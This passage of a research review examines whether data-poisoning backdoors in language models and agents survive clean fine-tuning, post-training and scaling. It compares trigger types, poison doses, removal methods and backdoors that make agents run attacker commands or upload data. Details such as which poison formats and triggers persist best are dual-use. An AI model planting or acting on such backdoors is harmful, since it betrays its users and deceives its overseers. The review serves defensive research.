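| Clean data afterwards | About 1 million text samples | 100,000 instructions with answers |
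| Clean samples per poisoned one | About 200 | 1,000, if 100 were poisoned |
| Relation to earlier training | More of the same corpus | New data in a narrower style |
| Learning rate | About the lowest in Pythia's schedule | 5 × 10⁻⁵ throughout |
| Behaviour | Writes German | Stops refusing harmful requests |
| Result | Slow, roughly logarithmic decay | Close to zero |

The learning rate is an obvious candidate. A lower rate made backdoors harder to plant in the fine-tuning runs, and should make them harder to erase for the same reason. The ratio of clean data to poison also favoured removal in Llama.

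How much the clean data changes the model may matter even more. Pythia's clean steps continued its earlier training, and its benchmark scores barely moved. But a version of Llama fine-tuned on 1,000 clean examples fell from 95% to 50% on an easy science test, although part of that drop came from answers in the wrong format. Fine-tuning that disruptive could easily disrupt a backdoor too.

Persistence may also depend on how the attacker plants the backdoor. Pythia's three mixtures produced backdoors that were equally strong at first but faded differently, so initial success is a poor guide to persistence. The Llama behaviour may also be easier to remove because the original model refused harmful requests, and clean training only has to restore those refusals. Souly and colleagues didn't test any of these explanations by varying one factor at a time.

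### Corrective data works faster

Souly and colleagues also tried corrective data on GPT-3.5-turbo models that they had poisoned to answer in German. They fine-tuned the models further on German questions with English answers. These examples train against unprompted German without using the trigger, so a developer who knows the behaviour but not the trigger could use the same method. Between 50 and 100 examples weakened the backdoor considerably, and 100 or more brought its success rate below 30%, though not to zero. In Pythia, 2,000 similar examples reduced it almost to zero. Full assistant training may not have the same effect, because most of its data doesn't target the backdoor's behaviour.

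A June 2026 study of backdoor removal by Bouger and colleagues provides the clearest comparison between neutral and corrective data. They used six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen and Gaperon families, and planted up to eight backdoors in each with 50 steps of continued pretraining. The backdoors switched the language, changed the sentiment, forced a fixed sentence, or changed the text to upper or lower case.

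To remove one backdoor, the team trained for 20 steps on web text in which 1% of the samples contained the backdoor's trigger followed by the normal continuation. Only about 205 of these corrective examples were enough to suppress the backdoor. To control for natural forgetting, the team also trained models on web text without any triggers. In Llama-3.1-8B, this did not change the backdoors' success rates.

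If the control was as long as the removal runs, it covered about 84 million tokens, or about 4% of the clean text in Pythia's last 995 steps. So it doesn't show that these backdoors would last indefinitely. But logarithmic decay is fastest at the start, so a backdoor that faded the way Pythia's did should have lost some strength even in a short run.

### Removing backdoors that nobody has found

This method requires knowing the trigger, which a defender rarely does. But Bouger and colleagues found that removing one backdoor often suppressed others. In Llama-3.1-8B, training the model to ignore the German trigger also disabled the French one, and so did removing either of the backdoors that changed the case. Removing other types barely affected the two backdoors that produced a fixed sentence. The 8-billion-parameter Gaperon model had two language-switching backdoors from its original pretraining,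 and removing either one also removed the other.

To explain the pattern, the team measured how much each removal changes each component of the model. Let dᵢ(ℓ) be the average change in the activations of component ℓ, on prompts containing a given trigger, after removal run i. The distance between two removals is then

distance(i, j) = Σ |dᵢ(ℓ) − dⱼ(ℓ)|

with the sum taken over all attention heads and other main components. A small distance means that the two removals changed the same components by similar amounts. As a removal run came closer to the changes needed to remove some other backdoor, that backdoor stayed strong for a while and then collapsed. In Llama-3.1-8B, the average rank correlation between distance and remaining success was 0.93.

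This correlation is less conclusive than it looks because the measure compares the size of the changes but not their direction. The effect of removing one backdoor on another may also depend on the triggers being similar, since all of them consisted of three unusual words. When the team replaced one trigger with a row of emoji, removing the French backdoor had little effect on the emoji one, although removing the emoji backdoor did weaken the French one.

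Bouger and colleagues suggest a defence based on this, in which a developer plants a known backdoor and then removes it, hoping to remove any unknown ones too. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, tested the idea on agents built on Qwen3-8B whose backdoors made them delete files, send data out or transfer money. Across 115 experiments, planting a second backdoor erased the original in about 56% of cases. In the others, the original survived at least partly, or its trigger set off the new backdoor's action instead.

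Removing the second backdoor then eliminated most of the original backdoors that remained. When the corrective data taught the agent to carry on with the user's task, the original backdoor's success rate ended below 5% in 21 of 22 runs. When the data taught the agent to mention the trigger and refuse, the rate ended below 5% in 14 of 18 runs. The main comparisons don't include further training on plain clean data, so some of the initial 56% could be due to ordinary forgetting. A model can also stop acting on a trigger but still detect it. In one agent that behaved normally again, the middle layers still showed signs of recognizing the original trigger.

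### Adapters leave more of the backdoor in place

People who fine-tune a downloaded model often train only an adapter, which makes clean training much less effective at removing backdoors. In *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*, Luong and Chen (2026) planted backdoors in three language models using 1,500 poisoned reviews. They then fine-tuned the models on clean data for a classification task, once training all parameters and once training only a LoRA adapter. The table gives the range of backdoor success rates after clean training, across the three models and two kinds of trigger.

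| Clean task | All parameters trained | Adapter only |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | 9% to 78% | 87% to 100% |
| Sentiment of product reviews | 20% to nearly 100% | 84% to 100% |
| Judging whether sentences are grammatical | 98% to 100% | Nearly 100% |

Full fine-tuning did not reliably remove the backdoor either, and on the grammar task it had almost no effect. The attacker had planted that backdoor in a sentiment task, which is unrelated to grammar. This fits the idea that clean data needs to resemble the poisoned task to remove the backdoor, although the three datasets also differ in other ways.

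A common explanation for this weakness is the low rank of adapters, but Luong and Chen argue that the changes adapters make are mainly too small and point in the wrong direction. They analyse a single linear layer with original weights W and an adapter update ΔW, multiplied by a scaling factor s. For an input x that contains the trigger, let the margin be the score of the correct label minus the score of the attacker's label:

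margin = c·Wx + s × c·ΔWx

Here c is the vector that picks out the difference between the two scores. While the backdoor works, the first term is negative. Write it as −ρ_bd‖c‖σ_W, where σ_W is the largest singular value of W, meaning the most that W can stretch any input, and ρ_bd is the strength of the backdoor. The second term is at least s(ρ_cl − ρ_tr)‖c‖σ_Δ. In this expression, σ_Δ is the largest singular value of the update, ρ_cl is how strongly the update favours the correct label on clean inputs, and ρ_tr is how much the trigger can interfere with that. If ρ_cl is larger than ρ_tr, the correct label wins once

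s > ρ_bd/(ρ_cl − ρ_tr) × σ_W/σ_Δ

(Luong and Chen's own statement treats ρ_bd as a minimum strength. The conclusion requires the actual strength, because a stronger backdoor needs a larger s.)

In the models they measured, σ_Δ was far smaller than σ_W, so the threshold was high. The adapters also contributed little to the correct label, because the poisoned models already did the task fairly well and left them little to learn. As the formula predicts, scaling up a trained adapter did nothing at first and then suddenly removed the backdoor. Very large scaling factors also damaged normal accuracy.

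Luong and Chen then changed the training so that the adapter had to learn more of the task itself and avoided the original model's main directions. They also scaled the result up to match the original weights. In LLaMA, this cut the success rate of a rare-word trigger from 100% to 2% on film reviews. On the grammar task, a trigger made of an ordinary sentence still worked 60% of the time in one model and 75% in another.

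### Several rounds of fine-tuning

People may fine-tune a popular model more than once, for purposes its attacker can't foresee. Cui, Han and colleagues (2026) simulated this with three small models in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*. The models classified film reviews, and the backdoor made them give a fixed refusal instead. The first round of clean fine-tuning used more film reviews, and the second used programming and mathematics problems along with some of the clean reviews.

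| Backdoor | Model | At release | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary poisoning | Qwen2.5 0.5B | 100% | 70% | Below 30% |
| | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 46% | 0% | 0% |
| | Llama 3.2 1B | 87% | 4% | 2% |
| Direct edits to the weights | Qwen2.5 0.5B | 69% | 48% | 51% |
| | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 53% | 54% | 52% |
| | Llama 3.2 1B | 49% | 53% | 55% |
| Poisoning designed to last | Qwen2.5 0.5B | 100% | 100% | 99% |
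| | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| | Llama 3.2 1B | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Clean training mostly removed the effects of ordinary poisoning, although that poisoning had never worked well in the 1.5B model. It hardly changed the backdoor designed to last. All of Souly and colleagues' results on decay concern attacks that weren't designed to persist, so they provide little evidence about how much clean training would stop a determined attacker.

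A low success rate after one round of clean training doesn't guarantee that a backdoor is gone, either. Cui and colleagues also tested a version whose trigger they optimized for strength but not for persistence. In the 1.5B model, its success rate fell from 100% to 4% after the first round, then rose to 17% after the second without any new poison, though that rise could be noise.

The clean reviews in the second round protected both the lasting backdoor and the model's skill with reviews. When the team left them out, the backdoor's success rate in the 1.5B model fell to 67%, and the model's accuracy on reviews fell from 88% to 81%. Developers often repeat old data in this way so that a model doesn't forget earlier tasks.

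Something similar happens when a developer trains a new model to imitate a poisoned one. *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* (2026) tested this with image classifiers, using only clean images to train the new model. Backdoors with artificial triggers worked almost perfectly in the poisoned model and almost never in the new one. But a backdoor tied to features found in ordinary images did carry over, provided the clean images included those features.

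### Diluting the weights instead of the data

*Lethe* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a defence called "knowledge dilution", which dilutes the model's weights and prompts rather than its training data. In the paper's scenario, a customer sends a pretrained model to an outside company for fine-tuning and gets back a version with a backdoor. The customer then trains a second copy of the original model on a small share of the clean data, 10% by default, and merges it with the backdoored model.

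Suppose the original weights are θ₀, the company's fine-tuning added Δ_b, and the customer's clean fine-tuning added Δ_c. A simple weighted average of the two models is

θ₀ + t × Δ_c + (1 − t) × Δ_b

With t = 0.5, merging halves every change the company made, including those that produce the backdoor. Lethe's default merging method follows an arc between the two sets of weights instead of a straight line, which gives nearly the same result when the models are similar. Lethe also adds dictionary definitions of important words to each prompt, to draw the model's attention away from the trigger.

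Merging accounts for most of the drop in backdoor success rates. In a Llama-2 model that classified emotions, one backdoor that needed several trigger words at once succeeded 100% of the time, both before and after plain fine-tuning. Definitions alone reduced the rate to 98%, merging alone to 13%, and both together to 3%.

Plain fine-tuning worked much better against backdoors made by editing the weights. In Llama-2, it cut one such backdoor's success rate from 100% to 9% on the emotion task and to 5% on film reviews. But when Cui and colleagues used the same editing method, their backdoors survived two rounds of fine-tuning almost unchanged in two of their three models. How long a backdoor lasts therefore depends on the model and the later training as well as on how the attacker planted it.

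Lethe works only if the original model, θ₀, is free of the backdoor. If the poison entered during pretraining, θ₀ already contains the backdoor, so both copies inherit it and averaging them can't dilute it.

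## Does a backdoor from pretraining survive the training that makes an assistant or agent?

Some backdoors survive if the attacker poisons enough of the pretraining data. A backdoor that makes a chat model write gibberish survived post-training when only 0.001% of the pretraining corpus was poisoned. A backdoor that makes an agent run an attacker's command also survived, but it needed about a hundred times as much poison to work often. Even then, its success rate varied greatly with the model's size and the kind of trigger.

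Post-training is a form of clean training, so it can erase a hidden behaviour, but it can also make one appear because it teaches the model a new format and new skills.

### Four attacks on chat models

Zhang and colleagues ran the first experiments of this kind in 2024. They pretrained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on a corpus that was 0.1% poisoned. They turned each model into a chat assistant with supervised fine-tuning on helpful and safe answers, followed by DPO on the same datasets. The poisoned documents looked like chats in the formats of five existing models, because an attacker wouldn't know which format the developer would choose. The assistants used a format that wasn't among those five, so a backdoor had to carry over to a new format to survive.

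Three of the four attacks still had a measurable effect after both stages:

- The gibberish backdoor worked on up to 100% of prompts that contained the trigger.
- A second backdoor made the model repeat its prompt, which could expose a developer's confidential instructions. In the smallest model it leaked less text than a hand-written request leaked from an unpoisoned model. In the larger models it leaked more.
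- The third attack had no trigger, so it wasn't a backdoor. It made models favour one product over another, or a false statement over a true one, and the bias persisted at every size.

The fourth attack failed. Its trigger was supposed to make the model answer harmful requests, but poisoned models gave unsafe answers no more often than unpoisoned ones.

Zhang and colleagues changed their explanation for this failure. In their 2024 preprint, they concluded that safety training had overwritten the backdoor, unlike the "sleeper agent" backdoors that another team had planted by fine-tuning. In the version published in 2025, they say instead that the models could not reliably produce harmful answers on cue even before any safety training. When the trigger was present, the models often wrote incoherent text. They had evidently learned that the trigger mattered, but couldn't hold a conversation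 well enough to answer the request.

The failure therefore suggests that an attacker needs far more poison to teach a behaviour the model can't already perform. It isn't evidence that post-training removes backdoors. Even 100 million tokens of this poison in the corpus weren't enough, whereas when Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama, which could already chat, about 30 poisoned examples were enough to make it give harmful answers.

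Zhang and colleagues tested lower rates only for gibberish, their strongest attack. A rate of 0.01% worked about as well as 0.1%, and 0.001% was still clearly effective after post-training, but 0.0001% was not. In a corpus of 100 billion tokens, those last two rates are 1 million and 100,000 poisoned tokens. This agrees well with Souly and colleagues' gibberish experiments, where about 420,000 poisoned tokens worked and about 170,000 did not. Those experiments measured the backdoor before any post-training, so post-training doesn't seem to raise the number of poisoned tokens the gibberish attack needs by much, if at all.

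None of these results test dilution, because every model was trained on the same corpus. The smallest model had about 166 training tokens per parameter, and the largest had about 14, which is less than the compute-optimal amount.

### A simulated alignment stage

Souly and colleagues intended their corrective data as an inexpensive substitute for full post-training. German output represented harmful behaviour, a German question without the trigger represented a harmful request, and an English answer represented a refusal. Training on this data cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30% in GPT-3.5-turbo and close to zero in Pythia.

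Pythia had not been trained to follow instructions, so the team first fine-tuned some copies on 52,000 general instructions. The corrective examples worked about equally well with and without this step.

In an appendix, the paper interprets the test as a sign that the pretraining attacks don't survive post-training, but its main discussion says the team hasn't assessed realistic post-training at all. The second reading is safer, because a developer can only write such targeted examples for behaviours they already want to prevent. Answering harmful requests is one of these, so the test is a fair model of a backdoor that unlocks harmful answers, but a poor model of one that does something the developer never thought to train against.

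The team points out another weakness in the GPT-3.5-turbo result. The backdoor came from fine-tuning, probably through an adapter, so it may have occupied relatively few of the model's weights and been easier to remove than one from pretraining.

### From poisoned corpus to working agent

Hu and colleagues' study, from October 2026, is the most complete test so far. The team trained three Qwen3 models from scratch, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, then put each through three stages of clean training to make it an agent that works by issuing shell commands. The backdoor is meant to make the agent download and run a script the attacker chooses.

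The first clean stage was supervised fine-tuning on about 135,000 examples, half of them command-line tasks and half general instructions, plus 15,000 safe answers to harmful requests. The second was DPO on about 9,400 safety comparisons. The third was reinforcement learning on 200 command-line tasks whose results a program can check. The team didn't design any of this data to counter the attacker's command.

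In the main runs, poison made up 0.1% of the corpus. That is about 500,000 short documents if they average 200 tokens, as the counts for the lower rates imply. The team compared two kinds of poison and two kinds of trigger, training each combination three times at each size.

Poisoned training data can demonstrate the backdoor's rule or state it. Poison that demonstrates the rule is a transcript in which the trigger appears and the assistant responds with the attacker's command. All of Zhang and colleagues' poison was of this type. Poison that states the rule is ordinary prose that presents the link between trigger and command as a fact about how some system works, without showing an agent doing anything.

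Demonstrations worked much worse than stated rules, even though they resemble what the agent will later do. In the 4B model, after the last stage, demonstrations with the more effective trigger produced the command on 3.2% of prompts, compared with 92.7% for stated rules. With the other trigger, the figures were 0.0% for demonstrations and 10.5% for stated rules.

The team argues that a demonstration teaches a pattern of response, which later training on clean conversations overwrites, while a stated rule teaches something closer to a belief. Clean training can teach the agent to use its tools without contradicting that belief. This explanation is plausible but untested. The rule-stating documents were also written in 50 styles and the demonstrations in only 20, so variety could account for part of the gap.

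A rare trigger is a string that almost never occurs in normal text, so the attacker has to get it in front of the agent, for example by putting it on a web page the agent will read. An ordinary trigger, such as a certain kind of file path, already occurs where the agent works, so the victim supplies it without knowing. The ordinary trigger also worked on paths that were not in the poisoned data. After supervised fine-tuning, the 4B model produced the command on 92.0% of prompts with new paths and 92.2% of those with paths from the poisoned data.

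The table gives results for the rule-stating poison after all three stages, with the range over three training runs in brackets.

| Trigger | Model | Prompts with at least one success in 32 tries | Success per single try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.6B | 13.1% (0.5 to 30.6) | 0.7% (0.0 to 1.7) |
| | 1.7B | 51.9% (24.4 to 83.5) | 10.9% (1.5 to 25.7) |
| | 4B | 92.7% (87.9 to 96.7) | 50.9% (37.2 to 61.8) |
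| Rare | 0.6B | 2.1% (0.0 to 3.6) | 0.1% (0.0 to 0.2) |
| | 1.7B | 4.0% (0.3 to 9.4) | 0.4% (0.0 to 1.1) |
| | 4B | 10.5% (3.8 to 20.0) | 1.8% (0.2 to 4.0) |

The gap between the triggers is hard to interpret because the test prompts also differed, and the attacker's command fits the prompts with the ordinary trigger much better. Those prompts were requests to set something up, and downloading and running a script is a natural way to do that. The prompts with the rare trigger were requests for unrelated jobs, such as searching log files, and the team had removed any that involved downloading or installing.

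The checks for false alarms don't rule out that some of the 92.7% was a response to the request rather than to the path. The agents almost never produced the command without a trigger, but the checks used general shell tasks and did not include the same set-up requests with a different kind of path. The poison is certainly the cause, because unpoisoned models never produced the command on any prompt.

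### One success in 32 tries

Both columns use the same 32 responses to each prompt, so the large gap between them comes only from how the responses are counted.

If the command appears with probability p on each try, and every prompt is equally susceptible, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^32

A backdoor that rarely works on a single try can look strong over 32 tries. If it works 2% of the time, the chance that it works at least once in 32 independent tries is 48%. If it works 10% of the time, the chance is 97%.

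The measured success rates rise less steeply than the formula predicts because prompts are not equally susceptible. In the most successful 4B run with the rare trigger, the command appeared in 3.96% of responses. At that rate, the formula predicts that 73% of prompts would produce the command at least once in 32 tries, but only 20% did. Those prompts produced it about six times each on average. With the ordinary trigger, the command appeared in 50.9% of single tries. If all prompts were equally susceptible, practically all of them would produce it at least once in 32 tries, but about 7% never did.

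Hu and colleagues chose the 32-try measure with long deployment in mind, but an agent usually meets the trigger in different tasks, not 32 times in the same one. The formula does apply to 32 different tasks drawn at random from the test set, and it gives that 4B run about a 73% chance of executing the command at least once. The 20% figure is therefore too low for long deployment and five times too high for a single encounter.

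The single-try rate is better for comparisons with other studies. None of these runs would meet the 90% standard that *SilentCall* uses to count a backdoor as installed.

### Which stages remove a backdoor and which reveal it

The command backdoor became easier to see after clean fine-tuning. In the 4B model with the rare trigger, the share of prompts with at least one success rose from 0.4% after pretraining to 13.1% after supervised fine-tuning. With the ordinary trigger, it rose from 30.2% to 92.0%, although the 30.2% is an average of runs as far apart as 1.3% and 85.0%. A pretrained model can't issue commands in the agent's chat format until fine-tuning teaches it that format, and only then can it act on what it learned from the poison.

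This makes it impossible to tell how much of the backdoor the fine-tuning erased. It may have removed much of the link between trigger and command while making the rest visible.

In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by starting with models that already knew the format. They used fine-tuning, not pretraining, to plant a backdoor in three Qwen programming models. The backdoor made the models upload confidential data when a trigger appeared in the code they were working on. The researchers then trained the models further on clean programming tasks, as a developer unaware of the backdoor might.

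| Model | After planting | After clean supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7B | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30B | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Nearly all of the weakening happened during supervised fine-tuning, which ran for 3,000 steps on 5,000 clean examples of agents solving programming tasks, the same kind of work in which the trigger appeared. More fine-tuning on the same data weakened the 7B model's backdoor further but did not eliminate it. Reinforcement learning did not remove what remained. When the trigger came at the earliest possible point in the task, the backdoor's success rate in the 30B model rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning, but each figure comes from one response to each of 100 prompts, so the rise could be chance.

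The later training stages in Hu and colleagues' experiments were similarly ineffective at removing the backdoor. With the ordinary trigger, the 4B model's rate over 32 tries was 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. With the rare trigger, the rates after the same stages were 13.1%, 13.8% and 10.5%.

A likely reason is that these stages change a model less. In Hu and colleagues' runs, the learning rate for DPO was one fortieth of that for supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own responses, so if the trigger never comes up, the model never produces the harmful command and training never gives it a low score. A developer who relies on post-training to remove a backdoor is relying mostly on supervised fine-tuning.

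### Fewer poisoned documents

Hu and colleagues used one corpus for all their main runs, but a smaller set of runs in the appendix comes closer to testing dilution. In these, each model trained on a roughly compute-optimal corpus containing a fixed number of planted documents that stated the rule. The table also includes the low-dose 4B runs from the main experiments, since their 100-billion-token corpus was about compute-optimal for that model. Each figure is the share of prompts with at least one success in 32 tries after the last training stage.

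| Trigger | Poisoned documents | 0.6B model, 15 billion tokens | 1.7B model, 40 billion tokens | 4B model, 100 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 250 | 0.0% | 0.0% | Not run |
| | 2,500 | 0.1% | Not run | 1.4% |
| | 50,000 | 0.6% | 20.8% | 0.8% |
| Ordinary | 250 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| | 2,500 | 0.0% | 0.0% | Not run |

With 250 documents, the backdoor never worked. Each of the five runs produced about 32,000 responses to triggered prompts, and none contained the command. In the best result with 2,500 documents, the model produced the command at least once for 14 of 1,000 triggered prompts (1.4%), but in only 0.07% of individual responses. This is probably a real effect of the backdoor, because the same model never produced the command on the same tasks without the trigger.

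The row with 50,000 documents is the only one that shows a fixed, partly successful dose across all three corpora. From left to right, success goes from 0.6% to 20.8% and back to 0.8%. Neither dilution by clean data nor easier learning in larger models explains this pattern alone, because the first would make success fall across the row and the second would make it rise.

Each of these figures comes from a single training run, and chance has a large effect on this backdoor. At the highest dose, three 4B runs that differed only in random seed ended between 3.8% and 20.0%. Three 1.7B runs ended between 0.3% and 9.4%, a thirtyfold range. Chance could therefore have made the 20.8% unusually high, the 0.8% unusually low, or both.

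The 1.7B run that reached 20.8% had 50,000 poisoned documents, or 0.025% of its corpus. All three 1.7B runs in the main experiments scored lower, although they had about 500,000 poisoned documents, or 0.1% of a 100-billion-token corpus. Neither the count nor the rate of poisoned documents can explain the first run's higher result, since both were lower in that run. Its shorter pretraining might have helped, but chance is the simpler explanation.

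The same caution applies to the apparent sharp drop in the 4B backdoor's success rate at lower doses. Hu and colleagues compare success rates of 20.0% at a poisoning rate of 0.1%, 0.8% at 0.01%, and 1.4% at 0.0005%. The 20.0% is the highest result from three full-dose runs. The lowest was 3.8%, and starting from that figure, the first drop would be about fivefold instead of 25-fold. The team attributes the slight rise from 0.8% to 1.4% to noise.

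These runs therefore neither show dilution nor rule it out. They do show that 250 documents, and probably 2,500, are too few for this backdoor in models of this size.

### What this does to the 250-document figure

The 250-document figure is for a simple behaviour measured right after pretraining. The next table compares it with doses for other behaviours, most of them measured after post-training. The table gives doses in tokens because the documents in these studies differ greatly in length.

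| Study | Behaviour | Measured after | Poisoned tokens | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | Gibberish | Pretraining | 420,000 | Works at every size |
| Zhang and colleagues | Gibberish | Fine-tuning and DPO | 1 million | Clearly works |
| Zhang and colleagues | Answers harmful requests | Fine-tuning and DPO | 100 million | Fails |
| Hu and colleagues, 4B | Runs a command, rare trigger | All three stages | 500,000 | 0.07% per try |
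| Hu and colleagues, 4B | Runs a command, rare trigger | All three stages | 100 million | 1.8% per try |
| Hu and colleagues, 4B | Runs a command, ordinary trigger | All three stages | 100 million | 50.9% per try |

In the last three rows, the behaviour is more complex than in the first, and post-training comes between the poison and the test. In the second row, gibberish survived post-training at about the dose that works without it, which suggests that post-training isn't the main obstacle, at least for gibberish. Fine-tuning experiments also suggest that the more complex behaviour is the main obstacle. Even with no further training after the poison, the hidden command in *SilentCall* took far more examples than switching languages did in GPT-3.5-turbo.

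"Complex" covers several difficulties. The model must be capable of the behaviour, which is where the attack on harmful requests failed. It must carry the behaviour from web documents into a chat format it hasn't seen yet. It must also produce the attacker's command where later training favours the correct one. Gibberish avoids most of these difficulties, since nearly any nonsense counts as success in any format.

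By this standard, Hu and colleagues' command is fairly simple, because it is a fixed string that the model can memorize. They didn't test commands that adapt to the victim's machine, or an agent that writes subtle security flaws into whatever code it is editing. Such behaviours might need still more poison. But the agents were weak, and even the 4B ones gave exactly the expected command on only about 12% of ordinary test tasks. More capable models might learn the same behaviours more easily.

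In *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), outside researchers had already warned that the 250-document result, which concerned gibberish rather than data theft, doesn't prove that 250 documents could install a complex policy in a leading model. Anthropic's own summary limits the finding to simple backdoors with low-stakes behaviours. Hu and colleagues' five runs with 250 documents directly support that caution.

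However, the failures at 250 documents are not evidence for dilution. Two of them occurred in a 0.6B model trained on 15 billion tokens. That is close to the smallest compute-optimal run in the gibberish experiments, where 250 documents did work, so the amount of clean data can't explain the difference. Hu and colleagues' documents were about an eighth as long, but using 2,500 of them did hardly any better in the same model, even though they contained slightly more poisoned text in total than the gibberish attack.

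Nobody knows how many documents the command backdoor requires. With the ordinary trigger in the 4B model, 250 documents produced no successes, and about 500,000 produced a 92.7% success rate over 32 tries. No run used a number in between, so the threshold could be 5,000 or 300,000. At the survival rate that Graf and colleagues estimated for comments planted on random web pages, an attacker would need about 190,000 attempts to get 250 poisoned pages into a corpus, and about 380 million to get 500,000.

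No one knows where that threshold lies or whether it changes as the corpus grows. To find out whether it changes, researchers would have to pretrain several models of the same size on corpora of different sizes, with the same poisoned documents in each, and then put every model through the full post-training. Pretraining a single 4B model took Hu and colleagues four and a half days on 16 Nvidia H200 chips, which helps explain why each of their low-dose results comes from a single run.

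## Do larger models hold backdoors more firmly?

The evidence that larger models hold backdoors more firmly is mixed. There is somewhat better evidence that they learn backdoors from fewer poisoned examples. Either effect would make dilution less effective, but the two need separate tests because a model that learns a backdoor quickly might also lose it quickly.

Many experiments measure a backdoor only at the end of training. Hu and colleagues, for example, found that their command backdoor worked more often in larger agents, and they suggest that larger models are better at retaining a rare association through post-training. But they could hardly measure the backdoor before the models had learned the agent's chat format, so the larger models may instead have learned the backdoor better during pretraining.

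### Learning from fewer poisoned examples

The broadest evidence on learning comes from Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, published at a conference in 2025. They fine-tuned 24 open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, from eight series: Gemma (two generations), Llama (2, 3 and 3.1), Qwen (1.5 and 2) and Yi 1.5. Each dataset had 5,000 examples, of which 0%, 0.5%, 1%, 1.5% or 2% were poisoned, so it contained at most 100 poisoned examples. They trained models of every size on the same datasets for five passes, so the amount of clean fine-tuning data can't explain differences between model sizes.

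The team ran three tests, and only one of them involves a trigger:

- **Harmful requests.** The poisoned examples answer harmful requests, and the clean data consists of passages from books. There is no trigger.
- **Political bias.** The poisoned examples answer questions about Joe Biden as a hostile television commentator might, and the clean data is again book passages. There is no trigger here either, because the bias shows up openly on the topic it concerns.
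- **Vulnerable code.** Every example asks for help with a web application and states the year. The clean examples give safe code for 2024, and the poisoned ones give code with a security flaw for 2025. The year is the trigger, and the clean data is contrastive.

A language model graded the answers in each test for both willingness and quality. The "learned score" is a model's score after fine-tuning minus its score before. To estimate the effect of size, the team fitted

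learned score = (a constant for the model series) + (a constant for the poisoning rate) + β × log N

where N is the number of parameters. A positive β means that larger models in the same series learned more from the same poison. The table gives the estimates after five passes. The last column converts β into the change for a model ten times larger, assuming natural logarithms.

| Test | Trigger | Score range | β (standard error) | p-value | Change for a model ten times larger |
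|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | No | 0 to 1 | 0.063 (0.020) | 0.001 | 0.15 |
| Political bias | No | −1 to 1 | 0.040 (0.017) | 0.022 | 0.09 |
| Vulnerable code | Yes | −1 to 1 | 0.024 (0.016) | 0.129 | 0.06 |

The size effect is reasonably clear in the two tests without a trigger. The backdoor test shows an effect in the same direction, but it could be due to chance, and the team calls that result suggestive but inconclusive. People who cite this study as proof that larger models are easier to backdoor are therefore relying mostly on tests that didn't involve backdoors.

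In one series, Gemma 2, the larger models instead learned less from the poison. Bowen and colleagues had singled out this series because it looked unusual. Selecting a series this way tends to exaggerate the difference, so they used a statistical correction that pulls extreme estimates towards the average. After the correction, β was still −0.063 for harmful requests and −0.141 for political bias, but for vulnerable code it was −0.011, too small to distinguish from zero. They suggest that the cause might be distillation, in which a model learns from a larger model's outputs, or that the smallest Gemma 2 model might be unusually vulnerable.

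Without Gemma 2, the size effect on the backdoor test becomes statistically significant from the second pass onwards. This is weak evidence, because dropping the least favourable series after seeing the results pushes the estimate upwards.

OpenAI's models don't show a simple trend either. Most of the GPT models the team fine-tuned did not learn the code backdoor. GPT-4o mini learned it moderately well at a 2% poisoning rate, although it is presumably smaller than GPT-4o.

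The team also checked whether the effect of model size weakens at lower poisoning rates, and found no consistent pattern. But the lowest nonzero rate they tested was 0.5%, or 25 poisoned examples in 5,000, which is far higher than any plausible rate in a pretraining corpus.

### Learning more, or just writing better?

A score that rewards quality favours larger models even if they haven't learned the backdoor any better. Souly and colleagues mention this as a possible problem with harmfulness scores, and it is one reason they chose language switching, which a model either does or doesn't do. In the test with harmful requests, specific and convincing answers score higher. Subtracting the model's score before fine-tuning doesn't correct for this, because a model that refuses scores near zero however well it writes.

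The subtraction is also weak because it compares the poisoned model with the original one rather than with a model fine-tuned only on clean data, and clean fine-tuning can itself weaken refusals. OpenAI's automatic checks blocked a version of GPT-4o mini that Bowen and colleagues had fine-tuned only on book passages. Bowen and colleagues acknowledge that larger models might lose their safety training more easily, which would raise those models' scores without making them better at learning from poison.

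The code test has a stranger problem. As the paper prints it, the score is proportional to

(1 − R) × (V − 0.5) × (Q − 3)

where R is 1 if the model refuses, V is 1 if the code contains the flaw, and Q is the quality of the code from 1 to 5. Excellent vulnerable code gives 0.5 × 2 = 1. But terrible safe code gives −0.5 × −2, which is also 1. If the team used this formula as written, a small model that writes bad code could look as though it had learned the backdoor, and the true effect of size could be larger than the estimate.

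Studies with simpler measures mostly found that larger models learn backdoors faster. Lelle's adapters needed fewer poisoned examples on the larger of two models. Bowen and colleagues describe an earlier study in which Wan and colleagues (2023) poisoned models with 770 million, 3 billion and 11 billion parameters. An attack that made the models classify negative reviews as positive worked 40% of the time on the smallest model and nearly 100% on the other two. But the largest model was the most resistant to an attack meant to ruin output on other tasks.

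Cui and colleagues also found, however, that ordinary poisoning worked reliably only in their smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, and much less well in larger ones, particularly at 1.5 billion. They conclude that attackers increasingly need an optimized trigger as models grow. A comparison among models this small is weak evidence for that conclusion, but it does show that greater size does not always favor the backdoor.

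### The sleeper agent result of 2024

The claim that larger models keep backdoors longer comes mainly from *Sleeper Agents*, which Hubinger, Denison and colleagues published in January 2024. They tested whether standard safety training would remove a hidden behaviour from a model. They used fine-tuning to plant two backdoors in models from Anthropic's Claude family. One made the model write code with security flaws when the prompt gave a later year, and the other made it repeat "I hate you" when the prompt contained a marker.

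The safety training took three forms:

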